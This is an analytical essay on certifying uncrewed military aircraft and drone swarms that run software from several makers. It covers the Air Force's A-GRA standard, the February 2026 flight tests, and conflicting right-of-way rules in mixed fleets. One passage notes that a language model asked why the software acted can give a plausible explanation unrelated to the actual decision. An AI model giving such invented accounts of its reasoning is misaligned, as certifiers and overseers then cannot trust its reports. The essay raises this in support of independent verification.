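The US Air Force has gone further with its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which it uses for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. A human pilot directs the jets, so they are not strictly a swarm, but the same question arises about machines running software from different makers.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, the aircraft maker supplies flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely, while another company can supply mission autonomy, which decides how to carry out the pilot's directions. A-GRA defines the connection between the two. Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, describe it as a "platform agnostic messaging standard". Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air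 Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that it also comes with reference code and a development kit. The companies still write their own decision-making software, which the Air Force licenses from them.

Liu and Noble report that individual programmes add their own extensions to UCI, the Air Force's standard for command-and-control messages, and engineers then need translators between the variants. Suppose one maker's drones report how accurate their position is, but another maker's format has no field for it. A translator has to leave the figure out. If the receiving drone then assumes an error of 3 centimetres when the true error is 8, it keeps 5 centimetres too little room, which would use up the whole margin in the bridge fleet's safety case. The Air Force plans a common core of messages for the next version of UCI.

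### What the flights of February 2026 showed

In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had integrated their software through A-GRA and started flight tests on aircraft from two manufacturers. The claim about flight tests was slightly premature for Shield AI. The day after the announcement, the company still expected to start flying on its assigned aircraft "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

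Shield AI's software, Hivemind, flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A on 24 February. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes what happened next. After Hivemind had completed its tests, the aircraft switched to Anduril's own software, Lattice, which completed the same tests before landing. By the end of the month, the publicly confirmed combinations were these:

| Mission software | General Atomics YFQ-42A | Anduril YFQ-44A |
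|---|---|---|
| Collins Sidekick | Flown for more than four hours | No flight confirmed |
| Shield AI Hivemind | Simulation only | Flown |
| Anduril Lattice | No flight confirmed | Flown |

The flights are good evidence that one aircraft can carry software from two companies, but weaker evidence that one company's software can move between aircraft, because none of the three packages had a confirmed flight on both prototypes. Shield AI's Ben Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Hivemind had run on the General Atomics prototype only in simulation. It had flown on an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20. His account contradicts a news summary listed on the Air Force's portal for the standard, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, according to which Sidekick and Hivemind had each flown on both prototypes.

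Estimates of how long a swap takes also vary. Open Arsenal gives hours instead of months, and Bradley said a new aircraft takes weeks. MilitaryLeak's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril, Shield AI* (2026) reports that Anduril and Shield AI worked closely for several months before Hivemind flew. All three may be right if the hours refer to aircraft that already support the software. A buyer should ask whether a quoted time includes the first integration and the tests that follow it.

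The tests were basic, and Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with these aircraft, compared them to lessons for a student pilot, such as staying in an assigned space and avoiding other aircraft. Flights with several uncrewed aircraft together were still to come. Hivemind and Lattice may have completed the same tests in different ways, and could react differently to a lost message or a nearby aircraft that slows down late.

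Jensen wants to ask a large language model why the software did something, but this capability was still in development. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* reports that Anduril has built its own tools to help pilots understand the aircraft's decisions. A certifier would need to check such explanations against recorded data, since a language model can generate a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

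Both programs existed before take-off, and the switch in flight came between two sets of tests, so it was not online adaptation either. A swarm that changed software in the middle of a manoeuvre would have to transfer more than control of the aircraft. For instance, if one of the bridge drones had just signalled that it would give way, the new software would need that information.

### Updates that leave the aircraft airworthy

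In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force published A-GRA. One reason that matters to certifiers, given in the service's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, is that developers can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. A month earlier, Liu and Noble had more cautiously listed "reduced airworthiness impacts" among A-GRA's benefits.

The cautious version is easier to defend. Separate flight software, like a fixed safety layer under a learning policy, should spare the developer many tests, but the mission software still affects how often the flight software has to intervene. Airworthiness also applies to individual aircraft, so it doesn't cover limits on the group, such as how many bridge drones may cross the road at once.

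*Assured Armaments Reference Architecture (AARA)* (2025), which describes a US Army project, likewise expects well-defined interfaces to reduce regression testing. This is reasonable for components that depend only on the messages they receive, but drones in a swarm also react to how their neighbours move.

### A conformity test in four days

The Air Force Research Laboratory announced on 28 September 2026 that the Barracuda-M, a family of cruise missiles made by Anduril, met its Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA), as Satam (2026) reports in *AFRL Certifies Anduril's Barracuda-M as Open Systems Architecture Compliant*. In the interface test, an independent laboratory examined 14 parts of the system in four days, including the seeker, the autopilot and the mission autonomy.

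According to ExecutiveGov's *AFRL Verifies Anduril Barracuda-M WOSA Compliance*, the laboratory verified that the software architecture met the standard's requirements for the parts under test. The inclusion of "mission autonomy" on that list does not show that the laboratory approved the missile's decisions. The verification helps a buyer who wants to replace a component, but it does not measure how safely the missiles would behave as a group. Four eight-hour days would allow just over two hours for each of the 14 parts.

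Outsiders also had trouble checking the requirements. In May 2026, Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* still listed the standard as unavailable. Liu and Noble's priorities for the next release included checking whether the standard's messages would work for swarms from several vendors, and studying whether a weapon could change its guidance rules in flight after damage.

### Two approved policies that clash

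A mixed fleet can be unsafe even if every drone follows an approved policy and sends correct messages. Suppose two makers supply the bridge drones, which all broadcast their battery level and serial number in the same format. When two drones meet at a pier, the one with less battery goes first under maker A's rule, and the one with the lower serial number goes first under maker B's. Each rule works in a fleet of its own, because one drone always waits. But if a drone from maker A has less battery than one from maker B, and the drone from maker B has the lower serial number, both will go.

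When one of A's drones meets one of B's, each follows its own maker's rule:

| | A's drone has the lower serial number | B's drone has the lower serial number |
|---|---|---|
| A's drone has less battery | A's goes, B's waits | Both go |
| B's drone has less battery | Both wait | B's goes, A's waits |

If the four cases are equally likely, half of these meetings go wrong, and in half of those both drones enter the gap. A fleet with ten drones from each maker has 190 pairs, 100 of which combine drones from different makers. If all pairs meet equally often, both drones enter the gap in about 13% of all meetings. A collision filter might still stop them, but it would have to activate in about one meeting in eight, even if a certifier had approved it for rare emergencies.

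Conflicting rules of this kind contributed to a 2002 collision between a passenger jet and a cargo jet over Überlingen, Germany, which killed all 71 people on board. The jets' collision-avoidance systems had correctly issued coordinated instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. But an air traffic controller told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed the onboard system, so both jets descended. German investigators found that the published rules for using these systems were incomplete and partly contradictory.

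*Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a related problem for allied forces. Different algorithms may interpret the same information differently, and somebody has to decide how the machines should resolve those differences.

For the bridge fleet, a standard could settle the matter with a one-line shared behaviour specification requiring the drone with the lower serial number to go first. Both makers could keep the rest of their software secret. The rule would have to be in the fixed layer, because drones that were free to learn might stop waiting, and no message test would detect the change.

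A reviewer can easily find the clash by reading both rules side by side. If the drones used neural networks instead, testers would have to run simulations and flights with both makers' drones together, and repeat them whenever either maker changed its network.

### Four combinations of interface and behaviour

People often argue about "open" and "proprietary" software as if there were only two choices. A fleet can have a published interface and secret behaviour, or readable rules that run only on one maker's equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) draws a similar distinction between black-box and open components, either of which can go into a locked or an open system. For a swarm, the combinations compare roughly as follows:

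| | Open interface, readable behaviour | Open interface, opaque behaviour | Closed interface, readable behaviour | Closed interface, opaque behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Testers can connect a simulator and read the rules | Testers can connect a simulator but must infer the rules | Testers can read the rules but need the maker's tools | Testers need the maker's help throughout |
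| Changing supplier | Easiest | Easy to connect, but the new behaviour needs full tests | A rival can copy the rules but must rebuild the connections | Often means replacing the fleet |
| Tracing a fault | From the message to the rule | To the message and the action | To the rule, if the maker shares the data | Mostly up to the maker |
| Controlling updates | Reviewers can list what changed | Reviewers can check the version and retest | Reviewers can list changes, but the maker controls installation | The maker may change behaviour unnoticed |
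| Security | Attackers and defenders can study everything | Attackers can study the messages | Attackers can study the rules | Attackers and outside testers both have less to study |
| Performance | Some delay, and rules may be too simple | Some delay, but networks can handle continuous control | Close integration, with simple rules | Most freedom to optimise |

A-GRA has open interfaces but opaque behaviour. The interfaces give a certifier a common place to connect tests and record messages, which is an advantage over a closed system. They don't show why a system took an action, so evidence about behaviour still has to come from elsewhere.

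A modular system can still be closed. Bond (2023), in *Air Force Policy for MOSA Implementation*, found that Air Force programmes, lacking detailed guidance, had ended up with "modularized closed architecture". The bridge operator could buy a drone with a separate navigation module and still find that only one company could replace that module.

A maker can publish its drones' message format and keep the encryption keys secret, so the drones don't have to accept messages from strangers. However, an attacker who takes over one member of the fleet would have the keys and could send false positions in valid messages. Readable behaviour rules would help the attacker choose which false position to send, but they would also help defenders find the weakness earlier.

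It is hard to judge how much an open interface reduces performance. Liu and Noble leave tests of timing delays in swarm manoeuvres to future work on WOSA. If a translator added a tenth of a second at a closing speed of 1.33 metres per second, the gap would shrink by another 13 centimetres, more than half of the 20-centimetre margin between the bridge fleet's target and minimum spacing. That delay could be acceptable in a slower inspection but might be too long for a tight formation.

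Readable, restricted state machines usually beat small evolved neural networks on real robots, but a frozen neural network did well in wind. The bridge fleet could use a neural network to hold position and readable rules to decide which robot goes first.

### The case for open interfaces

RUSI's argument for open architecture is mainly industrial. European forces buy few cheap drones in peacetime, so manufacturers can't afford to keep large factories ready for war. Companies that normally make other goods could help with production, but only if they already have the standards and interfaces to connect their machines to military networks. Keeping software separate would also let a small company build a good drone without writing a complete control system.

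The commentary favours letting companies keep ownership of their software behind standard interfaces, with regular competitions for the contract. It suggests that governments often lack the engineers to develop such systems themselves, and that research budgets are easy to cut. This is a sensible argument about procurement, but the commentary contains no measurements of performance or safety and does not explain how a certifier would understand the software.

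The U.S. Air Force is trying something similar. In June 2026 it selected six companies to compete for mission software over six years, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It funded three of them for a first six-month phase and plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. All must keep complying with A-GRA.

Anduril's history in the programme supports the case for competition. The company learned in mid-2025 that it had not been chosen for the next stage of software prototyping. It paid for further development itself, flew Lattice the following February and was one of the three companies funded in June. But Anduril also builds the YFQ-44A, so it had an aircraft to test on, which a small software company might not have.

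### The case for closed integration

A company that controls the drones, the radio and the software can test them together, as they will fly. It can also shorten delays that a general interface has to allow for, and the operator knows which company to contact after an accident. RUSI concedes that closed systems can optimise performance within one family of machines.

Having fewer suppliers also means fewer combinations of versions to test. If three suppliers each have four versions in service, testers have 12 versions and 66 possible pairs to consider, compared with six pairs for a single supplier with four versions. Since the clash at the pier came from a pair of different versions, this is a stronger safety argument for fewer suppliers than the usual one about performance.

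Protecting intellectual property can improve safety as well as profits. Anduril might not have paid for another year of work if its rivals could have copied the result. If a military swarm's rules for avoiding obstacles were public, an opponent could use them to steer the drones into a trap.

These advantages are strongest for a small fleet whose supplier will stay in business and whose software seldom changes. They weaken as the fleet adapts, because the operator then needs frequent evidence about new behaviour from the supplier, which profits from calling that behaviour safe. Machines in a closed fleet can also run different software versions, and an outsider may be unable to tell.

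### Confidential access for certifiers

A maker can show its software to a certifier without publishing it. The certifier would need the source code, the network's weights, the training and test records, and a copy of the software that runs in an independent simulator. The EU's AI Act already lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of a high-risk system on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They must keep the code confidential.

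This would be especially useful for a mixed fleet. A certifier could run A's and B's policies together without either maker seeing the other's code, find encounters in which neither drone gives way, and report the conflict to both makers. If the makers agreed on a common rule, the certifier could publish it and keep everything else secret.

Makers may refuse to give an independent certifier access to their software, but buyers have some leverage. The Air Force will pay its full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. A buyer could also make payment depend on the certifier having access, including after an accident.

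When access is confidential, other researchers can't repeat the assessment, so the public has to trust a small group of people who may depend on the maker to explain its system. Even with a network's weights, the certifier would still need to run experiments, and have enough time and computing power to do so.

The certifier also needs continued access after approval if the drones can change. For a frozen policy, the certifier can store a digital fingerprint of the approved file and check the software on each drone against it. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*, Fink, of the swarm-software company Swarmer, says software updates can now happen mid-flight, so a check before take-off may not be enough. If a drone learns, its fingerprint changes with every update, so the certifier would need its learning log, or a fixed layer to fingerprint instead.
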